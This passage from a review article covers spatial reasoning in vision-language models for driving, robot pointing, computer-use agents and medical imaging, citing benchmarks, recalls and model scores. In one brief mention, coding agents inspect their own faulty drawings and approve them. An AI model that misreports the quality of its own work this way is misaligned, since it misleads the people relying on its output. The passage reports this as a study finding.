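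Confidence didn't fall with accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% on clean images to 29.5% in glare, while the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding this gap to its accuracy gives its average confidence, which was 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% in glare. The same calculation for Gemma4-E4B gives 92.7% and 93.1%.

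Mammen and colleagues also tried a better measure of uncertainty, which accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. Given one right and one wrong answer from Qwen3.5-9B, this measure picks out the right one 67% of the time on clean images and 60% in glare, compared with 50% by chance. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure is 51.7% on clean images. This signal is too weak for a car to use to decide when to stop trusting the model.

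One method emphasises the parts of an image that the model attends to. It raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on nuScenes questions with clean images by 8.0 points, but lowered its accuracy on a test of distances and headings by 4.1 points. The researchers think this is because the method adds no information about motion.

### Evidence that is only partly there

A single photograph can show a car on the road ahead without showing whether it is moving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) presents DriveAnswer, a test built around such cases. Each question comes in two versions, one with everything needed to answer it and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames or the view from another camera. The model should answer the first and decline to answer the second, even though the object is often visible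 in both.

| Model, before training | Right with enough evidence | Answered without it | Right to answer one and decline the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

The failure is most extreme on questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83.2% of these correctly when it had enough evidence, but handled both the answerable and unanswerable versions correctly for only 1.1%. It nearly always gave an answer, whether or not the frames could support one.

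Nguyen and colleagues then trained the first two models in the table on 13,215 such pairs. The share of cases in which Gemma-4-12B answered without adequate evidence fell from 30.4% to 0.4%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 50.7% to 1.7%. Both rates stayed below 2% after two further kinds of training. Accuracy with enough evidence also rose, to 81.5% and 84.2%, so here greater caution didn't lead to fewer correct answers.

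Locating the evidence was a separate skill. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B handled both versions correctly for 82.9% of the questions, but it also drew correct boxes around all the evidence for only 39.0%. Extra training on drawing boxes raised the second figure to 62.3%.

The improvement probably overstates how well the models would do elsewhere. The training and test questions come from different scenes but share a dataset and six question types, and the models may have learned, for instance, to decline whenever they are given a single frame. Training a model to decline one kind of unsuitable input often doesn't teach it to decline others, as the experiments with blank and mismatched images showed.

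In a car, declining to answer is useful only if it triggers an action, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor. A chatbot can stop after saying it can't tell, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers another 28 metres in the next second.

### VLMs in cars on the road

Researchers have proposed using VLMs in driving either to describe the scene and explain decisions in words or to produce the driving commands. The robotaxis now on the road don't depend on a VLM alone. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In late 2025 Waymo described a system in which a VLM trained with Google's Gemini helps interpret rare scenes, alongside a faster component that combines the sensor data.

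This division makes sense because lidar measures distances in metres, which even the strongest VLMs estimate poorly from photographs. But lidar can't show that a row of cones marks a closed lane, and a map may not include a closure that started an hour ago. A car needs some understanding of the scene to handle problems like this.

It is also where Waymo had trouble. However, the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

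Even so, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Safety problems had now stopped its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

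The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, on the same day as the first, concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. A software update had already fixed that problem.

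The crash record and the suspension are consistent. Crash statistics don't count a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody, no matter how much it endangered the people working there. Crash rates also average over every kind of road, while these incidents all involve one rare situation.

The incidents also came in clusters. Waymo cars drove into construction zones around Phoenix five times on April 19, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, according to The Washington Times (2026). When one car misreads a closure, others running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, which the next human driver would probably avoid, until somebody closes the road to them or changes the software.

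The official explanation for the spring incidents is a software defect, which the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded in 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall report quoted by The Washington Times, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is a failure of perception. In the second case, a car may have identified the closure correctly and entered it anyway, an error that a VQA test can't detect.

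Paoletto's account of the November ban gives no technical cause. The similarity to the spring incidents is suggestive but isn't evidence that the cause was the same or that a VLM was involved.

### From a point in the picture to a robot's arm

A robot told to pick up a blue mug must first find it. The VLM takes the camera image and returns a point on the mug or a box around it. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, for example, give a point as two numbers from 0 to 1,000, the first measured down from the top of the image and the second across from the left.

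Ordinary software does the rest. Suppose the image is 1,280 by 720 pixels and the model returns (600, 700). The point is then at row 432 and column 896, which is 72 pixels below the centre of the image and 256 to the right. A depth camera reports that the surface there is 0.8 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the target is

$$\frac{256 \times 0.8}{1000} = 0.20 \text{ m to the right}, \qquad \frac{72 \times 0.8}{1000} = 0.06 \text{ m down}$$

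and 0.8 metres ahead. The software knows where the camera is mounted relative to the arm, so it can convert these numbers into the arm's coordinates and plan the movement. The VLM doesn't have to estimate any distance.

The coarse coordinates do little harm, because one grid step is about a millimetre at this distance. A point that just misses the object causes a much larger error. If the model points at the gap between the mug and its handle, the depth camera measures the distance to the wall behind, perhaps 1.4 metres. The calculated target is then 0.36 metres to the right and 1.4 metres ahead, so a one-centimetre error in the picture puts the target more than half a metre from the mug. Software can prevent some of these errors by checking whether the target is within reach, or by using the typical depth of the whole object instead of the depth at a single pixel.

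For this reason, pointing tests usually count a point as correct only if it lies on the object. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two small open models on PointArena, a general pointing test. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 65.5% of 982 items and VisionReasoner-7B on 62.4%. To put a mug on a shelf, a robot needs one point for the mug and another for the free space. If the errors were independent, a model with 65.5% accuracy would get both right 43% of the time. Larger models may do better, and a robot that takes a new picture as its hand approaches can correct part of the error.

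The point a model gives a robot can be correct and still be dangerous. For example, a full kettle is easy to grip, but a robot shouldn't set it down at the edge of a table where a child is playing. ASIMOV-2.0, a robot safety test from 2025, covers constraints like this, where the danger comes from the situation rather than the object. Shayegani and colleagues adapted 164 items from it, in which the possible harm is to a person, the robot or property. Their study suggests that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in text may not refuse them when asked for a point or a bounding box.

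### Finding a button on a screen

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer for someone. It typically works in a loop, where it receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, gives the coordinates, and receives a new screenshot. Some agents also read the list of buttons and fields that a web page or program makes available to other software, so they can choose "Save" by name without giving its coordinates. That list is often incomplete, for instance in drawing programs or remote desktops, and the agent then has to rely on the screenshot.

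Screens are easier than roads in many ways because they are flat, sharp and evenly lit, but the targets are tiny. Suppose the screen measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and the agent's software shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 720. An icon 24 pixels wide on the screen is then 8 pixels wide in the screenshot, a quarter of the width that one visual token covers in Qwen3.8. If the model picks a point 5 pixels to one side of the icon's centre in the screenshot, the click lands 15 pixels from the centre on the real screen and misses, because the icon extends only 12 pixels to either side.

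Zooming in helps here much more than it does with questions about depth or layout. The agent can first choose a region, such as a part of the toolbar 960 pixels wide, and look at that region enlarged to 1,280 pixels. The icon is then 32 pixels wide, and the same 5-pixel error shrinks to less than 4 pixels on the screen. The software has to convert the position back:

$$x_{\text{screen}} = x_0 + x_{\text{crop}} \cdot \frac{960}{1280}$$

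where $x_0$ is the left edge of the region. If the region starts at pixel 2,880 and the model points at 640, the click belongs at 2,880 + 480 = 3,360. The price is an extra step for every small target, and an agent that zooms in on the wrong part of the screen won't find the button at all.

The effect of a misplaced click depends on what lies next to the target. Most misses hit an empty area or open the wrong menu, and the agent can see this in the next screenshot and try again. But programs often put "Archive" beside "Delete", or "Reply" beside "Reply all", and a sent message or completed payment may be impossible to take back. Even when a mistake can be undone, the agent has to notice it. The coding agents in the ActiveVision study sometimes inspected their own faulty drawings and approved them.

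Small error rates add up over a long task, as they do in pass^k. An agent that clicks the right target 99% of the time gets 30 clicks in a row right only 74% of the time. A sensible design therefore lets the agent open menus and scroll freely, but requires it to check the name of the button under the pointer or ask the user to confirm before it deletes, sends or pays.

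## Medical images

Mistakes about position in medicine can cause irreversible harm. *Your other Left!* (Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, 2025) lists cases where they have led to surgery at the wrong level of the spine, procedures on the wrong side of the body, and failures to notice that a tumour was close to a blood vessel. A VLM that drafts radiology reports therefore has to get the side, organ and level right as well as the disease.

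### Whose left?

Radiologists view a chest X-ray as if the patient were facing them, and a horizontal CT slice as if they were looking from the patient's feet toward the head. In both cases the patient's left is on the right of the image, as in a photograph of someone facing the camera.

Chest X-rays are conventionally displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the patient's left lung appears on the right side of the image. Suppose an X-ray 1,000 pixels wide shows a collapsed lung centred on column 700, in the right half of the image. A doctor asks two models which lung has collapsed, and both find the right spot. The first model applies this convention and answers "the left lung". The second takes the right half of the image for the patient's right and answers "the right lung". A doctor who followed the second answer would put a chest drain into the healthy side.

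*MedGround* (2026) used a VLM to check its training examples, and the VLM tended to reject correct statements about left and right in chest X-rays. When the prompt included a reminder of the radiological convention, in which the patient's left appears on the right side of the image, the share of examples the VLM accepted rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

The reminder helps only if the image is the right way round. To detect an accidentally mirrored image, the model needs a clue such as the letter L or R that radiographers usually place in the picture. The position of the heart is less reliable, because a few people have mirrored organs (situs inversus).

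### Looking at the scan or reciting anatomy

Wolf and colleagues built the MIRP benchmark (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning) to test whether models use the scan when they answer questions about position. Each question shows an abdominal CT slice and asks whether one structure is above, below, left or right of another, such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" A program outlines the organs, and the positions of the two structures' centres in the image determine the correct answer. Half of the correct answers are "yes".

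The team randomly rotated and flipped the slices, which shows whether a model uses the image or relies on anatomical knowledge. The liver normally lies to the right of the stomach, so a model that relies on anatomy will always give that answer and will be wrong whenever the liver appears to the left of the stomach in the image. The prompt told the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy.

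All four models, GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, scored about 50%, which is chance. The team then re-marked the answers to the left-right questions according to where the organs normally lie.

| Model | Correct for the image shown | Correct for normal anatomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

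GPT-4o's answers matched normal anatomy three times out of four but matched the image no more often than guesses would. It may have taken "left" to mean the patient's left despite the instruction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it also scored about 50% across all the questions, including those about above and below. The unusual orientations don't explain the result either, since GPT-4o and Pixtral scored at chance even in the standard hospital view.

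Placing numbers, letters or coloured dots on the two structures helped only a little. With the best kind of marker for each model, GPT-4o reached 59.7%, Pixtral 55.2% and the other two at most 53.9%. But when the team also removed the organ names and asked, for example, whether letter A was below letter B, GPT-4o scored over 85% and Pixtral 76.2%. These two models could compare positions on a CT slice reasonably well, but naming the organs made them fall back on where those organs usually are.

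Patients with rare anatomy provide a natural version of this test. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. GPT-5 scored 79.9% on the typical images and 43.9% on the rare ones, while three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. For situs inversus, most models placed the tip of the heart on the usual side. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most scores by 4 to 14 percentage points, but a large gap remained. Situs inversus affects only about 1 person in 10,000, so a benchmark of ordinary patients would hardly reveal this weakness.

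### Newer models

Some newer models have largely stopped confusing left and right. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked models to draw a box around a structure with a named side, such as the left kidney. In 56 requests, GPT-5.1 drew the box in the wrong half of the image 42 times, Gemini 3 Flash 18 times and GPT-5.5 never. GPT-5.1 did worse than chance, so it was probably placing the patient's left on the left of the picture. GPT-5.5's result is encouraging, but a model that errs 5% of the time would still make no mistakes in 56 requests about one time in 18.

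GPT-5.5 was much less precise about where in that half the structure lay. Its boxes had an average overlap of 0.24 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A fixed box in the centre of every image would score 0.10. The average overlap was 0.44 for the largest quarter of the targets and 0.06 for the smallest quarter.

Showing a model only the relevant region doesn't solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues cropped the images to the correct box, GPT-5.5's accuracy on short-answer anatomy questions fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. A crop that shows only one kidney, for example, no longer shows which side of the body it is on.

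GPT-6 Astra can locate structures in medical images better than some other general models. Rasheed and colleagues report that it scored 61.5 for marking regions in 2D images, compared with 35.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 81.8 for a specialised model. In 3D scans, its average overlap was 73.9%, compared with 46.0% for the next best general model and 59.4% for the specialised model, which is built on Llama 2 and so relies on a base model that is several years old. On microscope slides, GPT-6 Astra could often outline a cell nucleus but not name its type. It scored 23.8 on these tasks, compared with 82.0 for people.

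The clearest recent progress is on a different spatial task, judging whether two scans of the same brain line up. Hospitals and researchers often lay a PET scan, which shows chemical activity, over an MRI scan, which shows anatomy. If the scans are misaligned by even a few millimetres, the activity can appear to come from the wrong structure. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 52 well-aligned pairs and made a misaligned copy of each by shifting the PET scan by 2.5 to 10 millimetres, rotating it by 3.5 to 10 degrees, or both. They showed the models either the PET scan with outlines from the MRI on top or a transparent blend of the two scans. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Any examples given to the models consisted of one aligned and one misaligned pair, both labelled.

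| Model | Outlines | Outlines, with examples | Blend | Blend, with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9% | 59.6% | 54.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 54.8% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.3% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 81.7% |

GPT-6 Astra came only about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so the improvement was fast. How the images are presented still matters a great deal, however. With the blend and no examples, GPT-6 Astra never rejected a good pair but missed a quarter of the misaligned ones. With the outlines, it missed about half. Missing a misaligned pair is the more serious error in quality control, because the pair goes on to the next stage of the analysis.

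The way images are presented also affects diagnoses. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) had four VLMs distinguish two kinds of brain tumour from a series of MRI slices. Reversing the order of the slices changed GPT-5.4's answer for 14.4% of patients on one type of scan and 5.6% on another. Part of this is general instability, since rewording the prompt changed its answer for 8.9% and 5.6% of patients. MedGemma-27B, a model with medical training, changed its answer for 48.9% and 23.9% of patients when the order was reversed.

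### Checking a statement with a separate detector

Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*, take the comparison of positions away from the VLM. Given a CT slice and a question such as "Is the liver left of the spleen?", their agent works in four steps:

1. A simple parser, with a VLM as backup, turns the question into the triple (liver, left of, spleen).
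2. The agent matches both names to a list of 61 structures and stops if one isn't on the list.
3. A detector draws a box around each structure. It learned to do this from scans in which the organs had already been outlined, but it needs no outlines for a new scan.
4. A fixed rule compares the centres of the boxes.

If the liver's centre is at column 180 and the spleen's at column 390, the answer is yes, because 180 is less than 390. The agent keeps a record of every step, so a radiologist can see which boxes led to the answer.

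The agent, with Qwen2-VL as its language component, scored 94.1% on 938 MIRP questions about patients who weren't in the detector's training data. Qwen2-VL alone scored 51.6%. Of the agent's 55 errors, 28 came from imprecise boxes, 15 from misreading the question and 12 from structures the detector missed.

The comparison favours the agent, because its detector trained on other slices from the same benchmark and the VLMs had no such training. MIRP's answer key also comes from comparing the centres of organs, so the agent applies almost the same rule that produced it. Its score therefore mainly measures how well the detector finds organs. Abel and colleagues didn't test the agent against the leading models of late 2026.

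The agent compares two structures within a single slice and can't handle distances, overlap, or one structure lying inside another. Of the three kinds of harm that Wolf and colleagues list, it could help only with wrong-side errors. It can't help with the other two because a vertebra's level depends on its position across many slices, and the gap between a tumour and a blood vessel is a distance. Even for wrong-side errors, the rule gives left and right in the image, so somebody still has to convert the result to the patient's side and check that the slice isn't mirrored.

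### What a score can tell a hospital

A hospital that reads a benchmark score first needs to know whether the model used the images. The score can be misleading, since a text-only model succeeded on ReXVQA without seeing any. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by swapping X-rays. They asked 2,548 yes/no questions, most of them about whether a chest X-ray shows a certain finding, and repeated the questions about findings with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer should change only if the two patients differ on that finding.

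| System | Accuracy | Correct answers that changed when the finding differed | Correct answers that changed when it was the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

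The text-only model beat two systems that received the X-rays. On the part of the test where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, but always answering "yes", as LLaVA-Med did, would score 100%. The first three systems clearly used the images, but they kept about half of their correct answers when those answers should have changed. Even a perfect reader might not score 100%, because the labels come from written reports. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

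These results make some other scores harder to interpret. *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (Trinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on SpatialMed, a set of questions about positions and sizes in 3D scans. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2%, and a LLaVA-Med model of the same size as the one that always said "yes" scored 56.7%. Guessing gives 25%. LLaVA-Med may know more about CT scans than GPT-5.4 does, but it could also have benefited from patterns in the answer options. A hospital could settle this by exchanging images from its own archive.

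The choice of cases affects a score just as much. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. Doctors passed 47 of the 224 answers (21%), and the best systems passed 8 cases each. All seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray, and none graded the two sides separately in a child with a deformity on both sides of the body. The researchers chose cases that they expected to mislead a model, and many required a treatment plan as well as a reading of the image, so the pass rate doesn't predict how often a system would fail on a hospital's ordinary patients.

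ClinEdge also shows that the form of a question can affect whether a system passes. Seven systems answered six cases in both multiple-choice and open form, and 16 of the 42 verdicts differed between the two. On one neck case, one system passed the multiple-choice version, while all seven passed the open version.

Models' accuracy on difficult diagnoses has risen quickly. In the first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists scored 83% and the best model about 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro later overtook the trainee radiologists on the same 50 cases. The second version has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident answer earns full marks if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be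 dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists' accuracy. On the combined score, radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

Under this scoring, a model gains points by declining to answer cases it would otherwise get wrong. With ten points per case, a model that gives 120 right and 80 wrong answers, all with full confidence, gets 10 × (120 − 80) = 400 points. If it answered "I don't know" in 60 of the 80 cases it got wrong, it would get 10 × (120 − 20) = 1,000 points, slightly more than the radiologists.

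All these studies compare models with doctors or with an answer key. A hospital also needs to know how well its doctors perform with the model, especially whether they notice when a draft report names the wrong side. Doctors may also come to depend on the help. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. The study was observational and involved a different kind of tool, so it is only indirect evidence about VLMs.

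Tripathi, Seker and colleagues (2026) use 300 questions in *SPARC-Rad* to test side, location and the relations between structures, but only in scans from healthy people. They acknowledge that a spatial benchmark can establish little, and say a hospital would also need tests on patients with disease and at other sites, trials on new patients as they arrive, checks for bias, studies of how the tool fits into daily work, and monitoring once it is in use.

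US law also treats image analysis separately. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, but not software intended to analyse medical images. Because the rules depend on intended use, a company that sells a VLM for reading X-rays generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, whereas a general chatbot may fall outside them even if patients upload their scans to it. Sharma and colleagues tested the public chat apps because patients and junior doctors already use them.
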